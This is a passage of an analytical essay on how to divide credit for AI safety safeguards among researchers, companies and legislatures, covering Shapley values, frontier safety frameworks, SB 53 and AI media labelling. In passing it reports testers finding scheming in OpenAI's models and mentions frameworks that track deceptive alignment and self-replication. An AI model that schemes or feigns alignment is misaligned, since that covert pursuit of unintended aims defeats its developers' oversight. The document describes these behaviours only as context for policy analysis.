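An equivalent calculation shows why. It splits what each combination produces beyond its parts equally among its members. The researcher and the company produce 60, which they split two ways. The researcher and the two bodies also produce 60, which they split three ways. All four together produce 100, which is 20 less than the sum of those two amounts, so each gives back 5. The researcher gets 30 + 20 − 5 = 45, the company gets 30 − 5 = 25 and each body gets 20 − 5 = 15.

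Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, concedes that this gives actors a reason to split up. But splitting can also reduce their total credit. If either body could have done the job without the other, each gets 8.3, and the total for the regulator's side falls to 16.7.

How the actors are counted can affect each one's share of credit more than what they did. Sempere gives an example with invented figures in which a charity spends $100,000 on reminders and an Indian state vaccinates 500,000 more people as a result. If the government counts as one actor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share is about 45,000, at $2.20 each. Dividing credit for SB 53 would raise the same problem, because its three sponsoring advocacy groups could count as one actor or three.

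As a partial remedy, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 dividing the total among groups first, and then within each group. This would keep the regulator's side at 23.3 no matter how many bodies it contained, but the analyst still has to choose the groups.

It is also unclear what qualifies as an actor. If the Garante, OpenAI and the software fault that prompted the inquiry were all necessary for the Italian age check, counting the fault as an actor reduces the Garante's and OpenAI's shares from a half each to a third each. Most people would leave the fault out because it cannot deserve credit, but the formula has no rule that excludes it. Sempere acknowledges the difficulty and wishes for a method that did not have to distinguish people from objects, such as Newton from the apple.

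The Shapley value also ignores effort and willingness. In one example, a man hears of a worthwhile project and telephones a friend, who then provides all the money and labour. The caller gets half the credit because both people were necessary. OpenAI likewise gets at least half the credit for ChatGPT's age check in Italy, because only OpenAI could build it, even though the company denied that the law required one. An actor earns a share for being able to block a safeguard, just as it does for working on one. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player" in a game, and a player who can block the result has good prospects, whether or not that player deserves praise.

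### Deciding what to fund next

Advocates on both sides claim certainty. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the same forum, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative situations. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) holds that the philosopher Derek Parfit settled the matter the other way in 1984. It accepts that credit can total more than 100%, as when two of three judges vote for a debater, and the debater and both judges were each necessary to the win. A reader commenting on that essay identifies the source of much of the disagreement, which is that dividing credit for something that has happened is a different task from choosing what to do.

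In Parfit's best-known case, four people can save a hundred lives only if all of them take part, but one of them could instead save fifty alone. Dividing the lives equally credits that person with only 25 for joining, and so recommends the worse choice. The Shapley value takes into account the fifty lives the person could have saved alone and credits them with 62.5 for joining, which favors the better choice. Parfit's case therefore refutes equal division but not Shapley's rule.

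The philosopher Toby Ord raised a harder objection in reply to Sempere's first post. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project. Alice's money would now yield 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere, but if her share of the credit is 7.5, she gets more credit by going elsewhere and making the world worse. The objection holds against that calculation, which leaves out what Alice could do alone. Counting the 10 units she could produce by herself raises her share of the joint project to 12.5, so she joins.

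This repair makes the Shapley value unnecessary for deciding what to do. Once the analyst has fixed what every smaller group could achieve, Alice's choice changes only the value of the full group, and her share rises or falls with that value. The choice that gives her the largest share is therefore always the one with the best total, which the analyst could find by comparing outcomes directly.

The uncorrected share can badly mislead a funder. In the three-actor illustration, funding the regulator's work adds nothing if nobody has proposed the test, 60 points if the researcher has proposed it and the company has declined to adopt it, and 40 points if the company has already adopted it. The regulator's share of 23.3 points is a weighted average of these figures and matches none of them. A foundation that knows the company has adopted the test should use 40, and should fund the regulator's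 work over another project worth 30.

Sempere replies to Ord that taking other people's commitments as given invites manipulation, since Bob could commit early to a favourite project to attract Alice's money. He also discusses a real dilemma from 2014 involving GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In his rounded figures, GiveWell thought one health charity should receive $6 million, while a donor with $1 million to give wanted it to receive up to $8 million. If the donor revealed the plan to give, GiveWell would steer other money away and the charity would end up with about $6 million, instead of the $7 million it would get if the donor kept quiet.

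Funders of AI safety work could face the same problem, because a company that expects a foundation to pay for outside testing has a reason not to pay for it itself. This is a good reason to predict how others will respond and to agree in advance how to split costs. It does not show that a funder should ignore marginal effects, since these include others' responses.

Funders also have to choose before they know which project will succeed. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" is the degree of responsibility an actor could expect, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds a live bullet. Afterwards one marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each had a degree of blame of 1/10. The same reasoning applies if a foundation supports ten equally promising proposals for a safety test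 and a regulator will adopt one. Afterwards one team gets the proposer's entire share of the credit, but that is a poor reason to have funded only that team, because all ten had equal prospects when the foundation chose them.

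## Proposing a safeguard first and writing it into law

A researcher who proposes a safety test and a legislature that makes it compulsory do different work, even if the Shapley value gives them equal shares. The originator of a safeguard is the first to describe it and argue for it, while the codifier makes it a written duty in a law, code or contract, as California did with system cards. Whether codifying a safeguard mattered depends on what companies were already doing and what they would have done without the duty.

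The frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required protections, is a good test of the distinction. It went from a nonprofit's proposal to a state statute in about two years, and several parties have a claim to credit for it.

### The norm life cycle

Political scientists often use a model from international relations to explain how new standards spread. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct, into three stages, each with its own actors and motives.

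The first stage is emergence. Norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about how others should behave, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such efforts mainly to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from and must displace older standards. Dunant and his colleagues, for example, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

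The second stage, the cascade, begins at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely comes before a third of states have adopted the norm. Other states then follow quickly, even without much pressure at home. Governments, international organisations and campaign networks press these states through praise, censure and monitoring. The states give in because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and be well thought of. Twenty states accepted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

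The third stage is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professional training and habit keep it in place. Many norms never get this far, or even reach a tipping point.

This model has no separate stage for codification. Finnemore and Sikkink think that in most cases a norm has to enter specific rules and organisations before it can tip, because written rules settle what the norm is, what breaks it and how others should respond. But they also note that women's suffrage cascaded before any international rule required it. A codifier may therefore have started a cascade or only recorded one already under way, and the model gives no way to tell which happened in a particular case.

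### What a written duty adds and what it can lose

A voluntary policy binds only the company that adopts it, whereas a law can also bind companies that don't want to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model. In June, however, the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos.

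A law can also attach penalties and deadlines. California's SB 53 allows fines and generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Finally, a law makes a practice harder to abandon. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while California's legislature would have to repeal SB 53. But a higher authority can remove many laws at once. A draft federal bill published in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would set aside state laws on AI development for three years, although it would impose duties built on the same elements.

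Safeguards can become weaker when they are written into law, because legislators negotiate with the companies they intend to regulate. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk. The final version dropped this ban, along with whistleblower protections. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in the CSIS comparison includes that requirement.

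Written law may also be slower to change, but voluntary policies go out of date too. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that OpenAI's December 2023 framework did not cover scheming, which testers later found in OpenAI's own models. Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend.

### Frontier safety frameworks, from proposal to statute

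Dates alone do not identify who originated a safeguard, as three announcements from September 2023 show. On 13 September TIME reported that Senator Scott Wiener had drafted SB 294, a bill to make AI companies test their most advanced models and plan for what they found. On 19 September Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind. The proposal Anthropic had drawn on was published last, on 26 September, by ARC Evals, the nonprofit evaluation group now called METR.

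The acknowledgements suggest a different order. Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the announcement of SB 294 by Senator Scott Wiener's office, mentions that the drafters consulted the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent organisation, and quotes its founder, Paul Christiano, in support. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and thanks many others who had worked on similar ideas. It says METR had been "consulting with several parties", and a footnote there cites Wiener's press release, Anthropic's announcement and a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The apparent rivals, Anthropic's framework and SB 294, therefore probably shared a source.

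In a non-binding proposal, ARC Evals said that a developer should state in advance which capabilities it could handle safely and what it would do if a model exceeded them. A good policy would set limits, describe the protections needed to stay within them, commit to tests that would give early warning, say whether the company was prepared to pause, and let outsiders check that the company kept its word. The new idea was to tie the decision to stop to test results.

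ARC Evals also described such policies as a first step, not a substitute for regulation. It edited that paragraph on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that the original implied the opposite. Anyone using the current wording as evidence of what ARC Evals intended in September should check the earlier version.

Anthropic added a scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could replicate itself without help. The company promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model, and to pause training or delay release whenever its protections were inadequate for its models, a pledge it has since weakened. Anthropic and other companies had already promised the White House many of the level 2 measures in July, so the stricter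 levels were the new part.

Anthropic was the first company to bind itself in this way, and no law required it to. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the policy unilateral and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) names both ARC Evals and "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States as influences.

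OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safety measures, and continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, built around "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A later version added levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Each framework bound only the company that wrote it. The three companies used different names and scales, so the overlap in their policies is weaker evidence of borrowing than Anthropic's acknowledgement.

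At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which risks would be unacceptable unless mitigated, and identify mitigations. They also pledged to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks, though the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. The new element was a common deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Thirteen of the original sixteen had not previously promised to have such a framework.

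According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025. IBM and Samsung had published related documents instead. An undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes seven other signatories that had published nothing. Nvidia later did, so the remaining six of the twenty signatories are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

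The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains in detail how to comply. Pistillo found the core elements of the company frameworks in the Code's second draft. The Code added a requirement for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model had not yet reached, and covered harms such as large-scale manipulation.

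The Act applies these duties to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. The Act was the first measure in this sequence to bind companies that had made no promises. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations as of May 2026, and three trained with more.

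SB 53 made the framework a legal requirement for large developers, who must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, according to the statutory text quoted in a December 2025 edition of METR's comparison. Developers still set their own thresholds, but the legal obligation to follow their own policies was new in the United States.

It is unclear exactly which companies SB 53 binds. By CSIS's count of models, only OpenAI and xAI meet its revenue and computing thresholds. That count is probably too low, because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use and Epoch AI can only estimate it. But the companies most likely to be covered, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, had all published frameworks before the law took effect.

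New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, adopted California's size and revenue tests in its final form, so it probably binds almost nobody whom California's law didn't already bind. Its main addition is a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", meaning that its passage set a benchmark that other states then copied. Illinois departed from that benchmark with SB 315, which the state approved in 2026. It makes outside evaluation compulsory and, for the first time, places duties on the evaluators, who could face penalties for failing to carry them out.

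### Whether the life cycle fits

The beginning fits well. Christiano and his colleagues acted as norm entrepreneurs, ARC Evals gave them an organisation to work from, and Anthropic became the first norm leader. ARC Evals also described the route the norm would take. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, that critics would then compare the policies, and that this experience would help governments write better rules.

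A tipping point is harder to find. Three of the eventual twenty signatories (15%) had a framework before Seoul, and twelve (60%) had one by March 2025. The share passed one third between those dates, but that doesn't show that companies were copying their peers, because all twenty had promised to publish by a fixed date and the publication dates bunched before it. METR's December 2025 comparison still listed the same twelve companies, although a self-reinforcing trend should have brought in some of the other eight. The percentages also overstate how widely the norm was adopted, because they leave out developers that never signed.

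The pattern looks more like a response to a deadline set by governments than a norm spreading by imitation. This can still fit the life cycle model, in which governments and international organisations may press for conformity, but much of the credit then goes to the summit's organisers and less to the early adopters' example. There is also some evidence of wider spread. Pistillo reports that seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments, including promises to define baselines for safety risk. It would take separate evidence to establish whether the Seoul summit or demands at home influenced them.

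Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of critical states is more useful here than counting how many developers have a framework. A state is critical to a norm if the norm's purpose would fail without it. The ban on land mines went ahead without the United States, but a safeguard against catastrophic misuse could fail if a single company released a dangerous model. By this standard, six small or mid-sized developers without a framework may matter less than one leading developer with a weak one. The risk that one company could defeat a safeguard is also the best argument for a legal duty, since persuasion rarely works on everyone.

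Companies' motives are harder to establish. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their policies before any government required them, which is consistent with believing in them, though both companies may have expected regulation. Anthropic's attitude to SB 1047 is also ambiguous. Fortune (2024) reported that the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its possible harms to the industry, but remained wary of overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements. A company might welcome a law because it believes in the safeguard, or because it has already paid for the safeguard and wants its rivals to pay too.

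Another test is what the policies contain. METR compares them on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that encode it) and conditions for halting development. In the December 2025 edition of the comparison, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. The other six companies' policies have between four and eight, and Cohere's has the fewest.

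METR originally drew the nine elements from the three pioneers' policies, so the pioneers were guaranteed full marks. Their scores therefore don't show that they acted from conviction and the latecomers from obligation. Three of the nine later adopters included all nine elements, while the others published documents that met the Seoul promise more loosely. Such partial adoption is to be expected from companies that mainly wanted to conform.

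Even some companies that departed from the norm seem to have felt pressure to follow it. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people who depart from a norm tend to justify themselves, as the US government did when it explained why it needed land mines in South Korea. IBM and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments and did not publish a framework for severe risks, but they did publish something, which suggests that they felt they owed an answer. The other six companies' silence is harder to interpret.

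Internalisation has not happened, since legislators and companies still argue over outside evaluation, reporting times and whether the law should ever forbid a release, and researchers criticise the existing frameworks as vague and hard to verify. People have mostly stopped disputing the narrower point that a leading developer should have a published framework. Even some critics of earlier state bills now regard SB 53 as sensible and fairly light, according to CSIS.

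### The originator's claim and the codifier's claim

The argument for giving the originator most of the credit is that legislators in California and drafters in Brussels wrote duties whose main elements ARC Evals and Anthropic had already set out. CSIS also finds that state bills close to industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. On that view, early adopters gave legislators a version of the safeguard that could pass, and without it they might have had nothing to codify.

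Senator Scott Wiener's three AI bills lend some support to the idea that a safeguard is easier to write into law once companies already practice it. In 2023 his office presented SB 294 as a new framework to be filled in after consultation. In 2024 it described SB 1047 as helping to codify best practices developed by a federal research consortium. In 2025 it announced that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by California's own developers and would create a level playing field. By then Wiener could point to companies already doing what the bill required. But SB 53 also required less than SB 1047, so the comparison cannot show whether existing practice or lighter requirements helped it become law.

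Someone else might soon have proposed something similar, since legislators, British officials and the White House were all working on the safety of advanced models in 2023. The but-for test therefore depends on what they would have done without ARC Evals. Wiener's drafters consulted its parent organisation, and ARC Evals appears to have consulted British officials too, so neither group was a fully independent replacement. Without ARC Evals, their proposals might have been later or vaguer. The delay would therefore probably have been longer than the three announcements in September suggest, though the record does not show how long.

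Different components of a law can also have different originators. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which decides whom SB 53 covers, came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. ARC Evals had proposed the framework a month earlier. CSIS doubts that any one jurisdiction exported the whole package, and attributes the convergence to the same companies, academics and campaigners working in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. CSIS seems right about the later texts, but the acknowledgements of 2023 still identify a source for the central idea.

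The argument for crediting the codifier is that companies can ignore, weaken or withdraw a promise that carries no penalty. Six of the twenty Seoul signatories apparently never published a framework. SB 53 does little to fix that failure, because those six are unlikely to meet its revenue and computing thresholds. Most of the companies it does cover had already published frameworks, so the law had added almost nothing to the number in existence when it took effect.

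Its main contribution is to keep frameworks in place, which depends on what companies would otherwise do later. Suppose a developer has a framework when the law takes effect, and an analyst considers the next five years. Without the law, there is a fixed chance at the end of each year that the developer abandons its framework for good. With the law, the framework stays for all five years. These figures are invented, but they show how the codifier's credit varies:

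| Chance of abandonment each year | Expected years in force without the law | Years the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 11% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 |

If the first frameworks would have arrived a year later without ARC Evals, but the law would have come when it did, the proposal added one year for the same developer. The codifier then deserves more credit than the originator if the yearly chance of abandonment is above about 11%, and less if it is below.

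None of the twelve companies on METR's list dropped its framework between March and December 2025, which suggests that abandonment is rare. But legislators in California and New York were considering frontier AI bills for much of that time, so the period doesn't clearly show what companies would do without the prospect of legislation. Companies can also keep a framework but weaken it. SB 53 protects less against this than against abandonment, because it requires a developer to follow its policy but lets the developer set the thresholds. The law might also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since a promise to halt development is legally riskier when the company is required to keep it. There was no sign of such a retreat before the statute took effect. In December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development, one more than in March.

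The codifier deserves much more credit for the parts of the law that companies had not already widely adopted. These include penalties, deadlines for reporting incidents to the state and, in Illinois, duties for outside evaluators. Credit for the existence of frameworks between 2023 and 2025 belongs mainly to ARC Evals, to Anthropic as the first company to take on the burden of adopting one, and to the governments that secured a deadline for them at Seoul.

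## Separate actors reaching the same safeguard

Parallel origination means that two or more actors arrive at the same safeguard without taking it from one another. It is easy to confuse with copying, in which a later actor takes the safeguard from an earlier one, and with shared ancestry, in which both draw on the same older source. For example, Anthropic and a California senator seemed in September 2023 to have each invented the frontier safety framework, but both acknowledged the same nonprofit. Other safeguards may really have had more than one inventor.

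The result of the but-for test depends on how the actors' decisions are related. Suppose one company adopts a safety test in March and a second adopts the same test in September. If the second copied the first, it might never have adopted the test without the first company. If the second worked alone, the first company's absence would have delayed the test's first adoption by only six months. If both followed a researcher's 2018 proposal, the first company's absence would again have caused a delay of about six months, but without the researcher, there might have been no test at either company.

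### How common multiple discovery is

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and discoveries with one discoverer "singletons". In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he argued that multiples are the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished, so other scientists later made them again. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also pointed to scientists' anxiety about priority. They behave as if someone else is about to make the same discovery, which suggests that many singletons would have been multiples if the first publication had not stopped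 others' work.

Merton's argument that discoveries are inevitable is hard to refute, because the rivals whose work would have tested it stop once someone else publishes. He qualified it two years later in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), writing that rediscovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians seldom know how many others were working on a problem when it was solved, and if a funder cuts that number, the discovery may not come for a long time.

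Measured rates of independent discovery are much lower than Merton's claim suggests. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies and estimates a rate of about 2–3% of papers. One of the better studies covers structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein model in a confidential database before publishing, so outsiders can later see who was working on the same protein. About 2.9% of proteins there had more than one discoverer. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that are recognisably important in advance, because more people work on them. Safeguards against a widely publicised harm probably belong in that group.

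Large groups of people making the same discovery are also more common than chance would predict. If discoveries came independently at a steady average rate, the number of discoverers per idea would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are rare. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found far more large groups than that in four datasets, including Merton's own 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu still endorse Merton's main claim. But in their largest analysis they identified multiple discoveries by looking for influential papers that displaced the same earlier paper, so almost by definition these discoveries share a starting point. Their data show that several people often take the next step from a common starting point, which is weaker than showing that each would have made the discovery alone.

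### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced the same difficulty in the 1880s. Edward Tylor had compared marriage customs across about 350 societies and read the patterns as evidence of a general course of social development. Francis Galton objected that Tylor needed to show how far the customs were independent, since some tribes might have "derived them from a common source" (quoted in Gilardi 2012, *Interdependence*). If ten societies inherited a custom from one ancestor, they provide only one observation of its origin.

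Political scientists study policy diffusion, which *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) describes as interdependence among policy choices. But Adam (2015) cites an argument by Volden and colleagues that governments solving the same problem separately could produce patterns usually taken as signs of diffusion. Countries that adopt AI labels one after another may therefore be copying each other or acting independently. To tell which, an analyst needs evidence about how each government came to its decision.

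### Five signs to compare

An analyst can compare five things, after settling on a precise description of the safeguard.

A later act cannot have caused an earlier one, so dates rule out some directions of influence. The useful date is when work began, but actors usually publish only when it ends, as ARC Evals did with its proposal. If two actors publish close together, the second had little time to copy the first's published text, but the two could have talked privately months before.

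Contact between the parties shows that copying was possible. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. The papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*, which is consistent with independent work, but Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory, and Crick had read a report containing her measurements. Contact doesn't prove copying, because people may meet after both have finished their work, or discuss something else. The absence of meetings from the public record is weak evidence that none took place.

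Shared staff and advisers can carry ideas between organisations that have no dealings with each other, so they are often a sign of a common source. But AI safety is a small field in which the same few experts advise nearly everyone, and some of them see a draft only after its authors have made the main choices. The analyst therefore has to find out what the adviser contributed.

Shared wording is usually the best evidence of borrowing, especially where the words or numbers are arbitrary. Lawmakers could have chosen many thresholds other than 10^26 computing operations, so its appearance in both President Biden's executive order and SB 53 is hard to attribute to chance. Shared technical vocabulary is much weaker evidence. Two texts may also match because both drafters copied a third, and a drafter who borrows an idea but translates or rewrites it leaves no matching words.

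A common event, such as a scandal, can explain why separate actors adopted similar safeguards without copying each other. Whether the actors still count as independent depends on the claim. If two regulators respond separately to the same scandal, they both depend on the scandal but not on each other. A but-for claim about one of them requires only that they were independent of each other.

### Labels and provenance marks

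Several governments and companies have tried to help people recognise AI-generated media. Some measures put a visible label on the image or video. Others attach a provenance record, which is data about how the file was made, or embed a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content.

| Date | Actor | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2019 | Yvette Clarke, US congresswoman | Bill requiring watermarks and disclosures on deepfakes; it never became law |
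| 4 November 2019 | Adobe, with The New York Times and Twitter | Content Authenticity Initiative, to record who made a file and how they edited it |
| 29 November 2019 | Chinese regulators | Rules requiring prominent labels on synthetic audio and video, in force from 1 January 2020 |
| 22 February 2021 | Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others | Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), to write a technical standard |
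| 21 April 2021 | European Commission | Proposed AI Act, with a duty to disclose deepfakes |
| 26 January 2022 | C2PA | First version of its standard |
| 10 January 2023 | Chinese regulators | Deep synthesis rules in force, requiring visible labels on misleading content and unobtrusive technical marks |
| 21 July 2023 | White House and seven companies | Voluntary commitments, including provenance or watermarking for audio and visual content |
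| 29 August 2023 | Google | SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated images |
| 1 August 2024 | European Union | AI Act in force, with Article 50's labelling duties due on 2 August 2026 |
| 1 September 2025 | Chinese regulators | Labelling measures in force, requiring visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata |

The measures that Adobe and the Chinese regulators announced in November 2019 are the best candidate for parallel origination. The announcements came 25 days apart, too close together for either to have copied the other's, and there is no public sign of contact between Adobe and the regulators. Both were responding to face-swapping software, which had spread from 2017, and a Chinese face-swapping app, Zao, had become a sensation that August. But the safeguards were different. Adobe's record was mainly for genuine photographs, so that creators could show where their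 work came from, while the Chinese rules required a label on synthetic media. They count as parallel origination only under a loose description such as "marks that help people judge whether media is real", and Clarke's bill met that description first.

Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC were developing to authenticate news, was closely related to the Content Authenticity Initiative. C2PA brought the two together in 2021. The New York Times took part in both, so they may not be independent inventions of signed provenance records.

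China's three sets of rules build on one another. The regulators published a draft of the deep synthesis rules on 28 January 2022, two days after C2PA released its standard, and the draft already provided for technical marks. The drafters must have settled on that idea before the standard was released, though they could have read Adobe's earlier publications. The 2025 measures cite the deep synthesis rules among their legal bases. Outside influence is more plausible for these later measures, because TikTok, whose owner ByteDance is Chinese, joined the C2PA effort in 2024, but the technical design suggests otherwise. A C2PA record is a cryptographically signed history of a file, while the Chinese metadata label mainly identifies the content as synthetic and names the service that produced it.

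The White House commitments are unlikely to have prompted the research behind SynthID, although they may have brought forward its launch, which came 39 days later. Google had already announced on 10 May 2023, ten weeks before the signing, that it would mark its AI-generated images. White House officials had met the heads of Google and three other companies on 4 May. That meeting could have influenced the announcement, but six days is hardly enough time to invent a watermark. The research followed academic work on hiding signals in images that goes back to the 1990s. C2PA is also an unlikely source, since its standard relies on signed metadata and Google joined the coalition's steering committee only in February 2024.

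The White House clause probably came from industry practice. It accepted either provenance systems or watermarks, which covered both what Microsoft was already doing through C2PA and what Google was about to release. Adobe signed the commitments in September 2023, nearly four years after it started its initiative, so they cannot have prompted that initiative.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against treating the companies as separate cases. Eight of the signatories developed audio or visual models, and six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee at the end of 2024. All six received full marks for provenance and watermarking. The other two did not, and one of them, Apple, scored zero.

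Galton's objection applies here. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a group of n related ones is equivalent to with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r measures how alike the members are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If committee membership fully explains why the six adopted these marks, r is 1 and they count as one case, so the eight developers provide three independent cases. If r is 0.5, the six count as 1.7 cases and the eight as 3.7. Nobody has measured r here, so these figures only illustrate how much an apparent industry consensus can shrink.

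C2PA membership is weaker evidence of who originated the marks. Adobe and Microsoft helped found C2PA, while Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the committee in 2024, after signing the commitments. In signing, they agreed to work with their peers and with standards bodies on a common technical framework, so joining may have been a way of keeping that promise. The six companies therefore did not adopt the standard independently, but Google could still have originated SynthID independently.

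Two duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have different origins. The duty to disclose deepfakes was in the Commission's 2021 proposal, before any White House commitment or the first C2PA standard. Negotiators later added the duty on providers to make AI output detectable by machines. The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods as ways to comply, so by then the drafters were drawing on techniques that industry and researchers had developed. EU officials had also just helped negotiate a G7 code of conduct, published in October 2023, that called for similar mechanisms.

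The EU has since changed part of the timetable in an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed giving providers until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks if their generators were already on the market, but negotiators appear to have moved the deadline up to 2 December 2026. Under either deadline, Google had been watermarking images for about three years before Article 50 could compel it to.

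### What credit a first mover keeps

If a second actor would have produced the same safeguard independently, the first can claim but-for credit only for the safeguard's earlier arrival. The size of that credit depends on how likely a replacement was. Suppose that without the first mover, someone else would have a fixed chance of introducing the safeguard at the end of each year. Over five years, the first mover adds an expected 4.8 years of protection if that chance is 2.5%, 4.1 years if it is 10% and 1.9 years if it is 50%.

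If Adobe had not proposed marking synthetic media, another group probably would have. Four groups proposed some version of the idea between June 2019 and April 2021, and even if only two of them worked independently of Adobe, the yearly chance of a replacement was closer to 50% than to 2.5%. Adobe therefore deserves little credit for the general idea, but more for the shared standard. Without Adobe, Project Origin would probably have continued, perhaps with a narrower focus on news, and companies might have adopted incompatible marks. Chinese regulators deserve nearly all the credit for compulsory labels in China because no foreign originator had the power to impose them there.

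The first actor to propose a safeguard can also lose credit to a later one whose version people used. Clarke's bill proposed watermarks and disclosure five months before the other measures of 2019, but nothing in the later record suggests it caused them. Merton described how a published discovery can go unnoticed until someone makes it again. He concluded that the second discoverer still contributes, because repetition makes people more likely to take up the idea. By that reasoning, Adobe's or Beijing's work would matter even if Clarke's office had described every element first.

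Authorship is easier to share than causation, because two people who have the same idea independently are both its authors. Scientists already act on something like this rule. Clancy reports that structural biologists whose rivals published first usually still published, and received only about 20% fewer citations than the winner. The difference grew with the gap between the two papers, perhaps because a long gap makes it harder to believe that the second team worked independently.

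## Measures companies take because they expect regulation

Companies that have never copied one another may adopt the same safeguard because they expect the same law. A company practises anticipatory compliance when it adopts a measure before any law requires it, because it expects one to. Political scientists call the wider effect the shadow of hierarchy, meaning the influence that a credible threat of government intervention has on supposedly voluntary action. "Hierarchy" here means the state's power to command. If such a threat led to a safeguard, some of the credit belongs to people in government, even if they never passed a rule.

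### Why a company would act early

A company that thinks a rule is likely may benefit from acting early, either because preparing in advance costs less than complying in a hurry or because a visible effort may convince legislators that they don't need the rule. If the company would not have acted without the expected rule, whoever made the rule seem likely deserves part of the credit for the voluntary measure.

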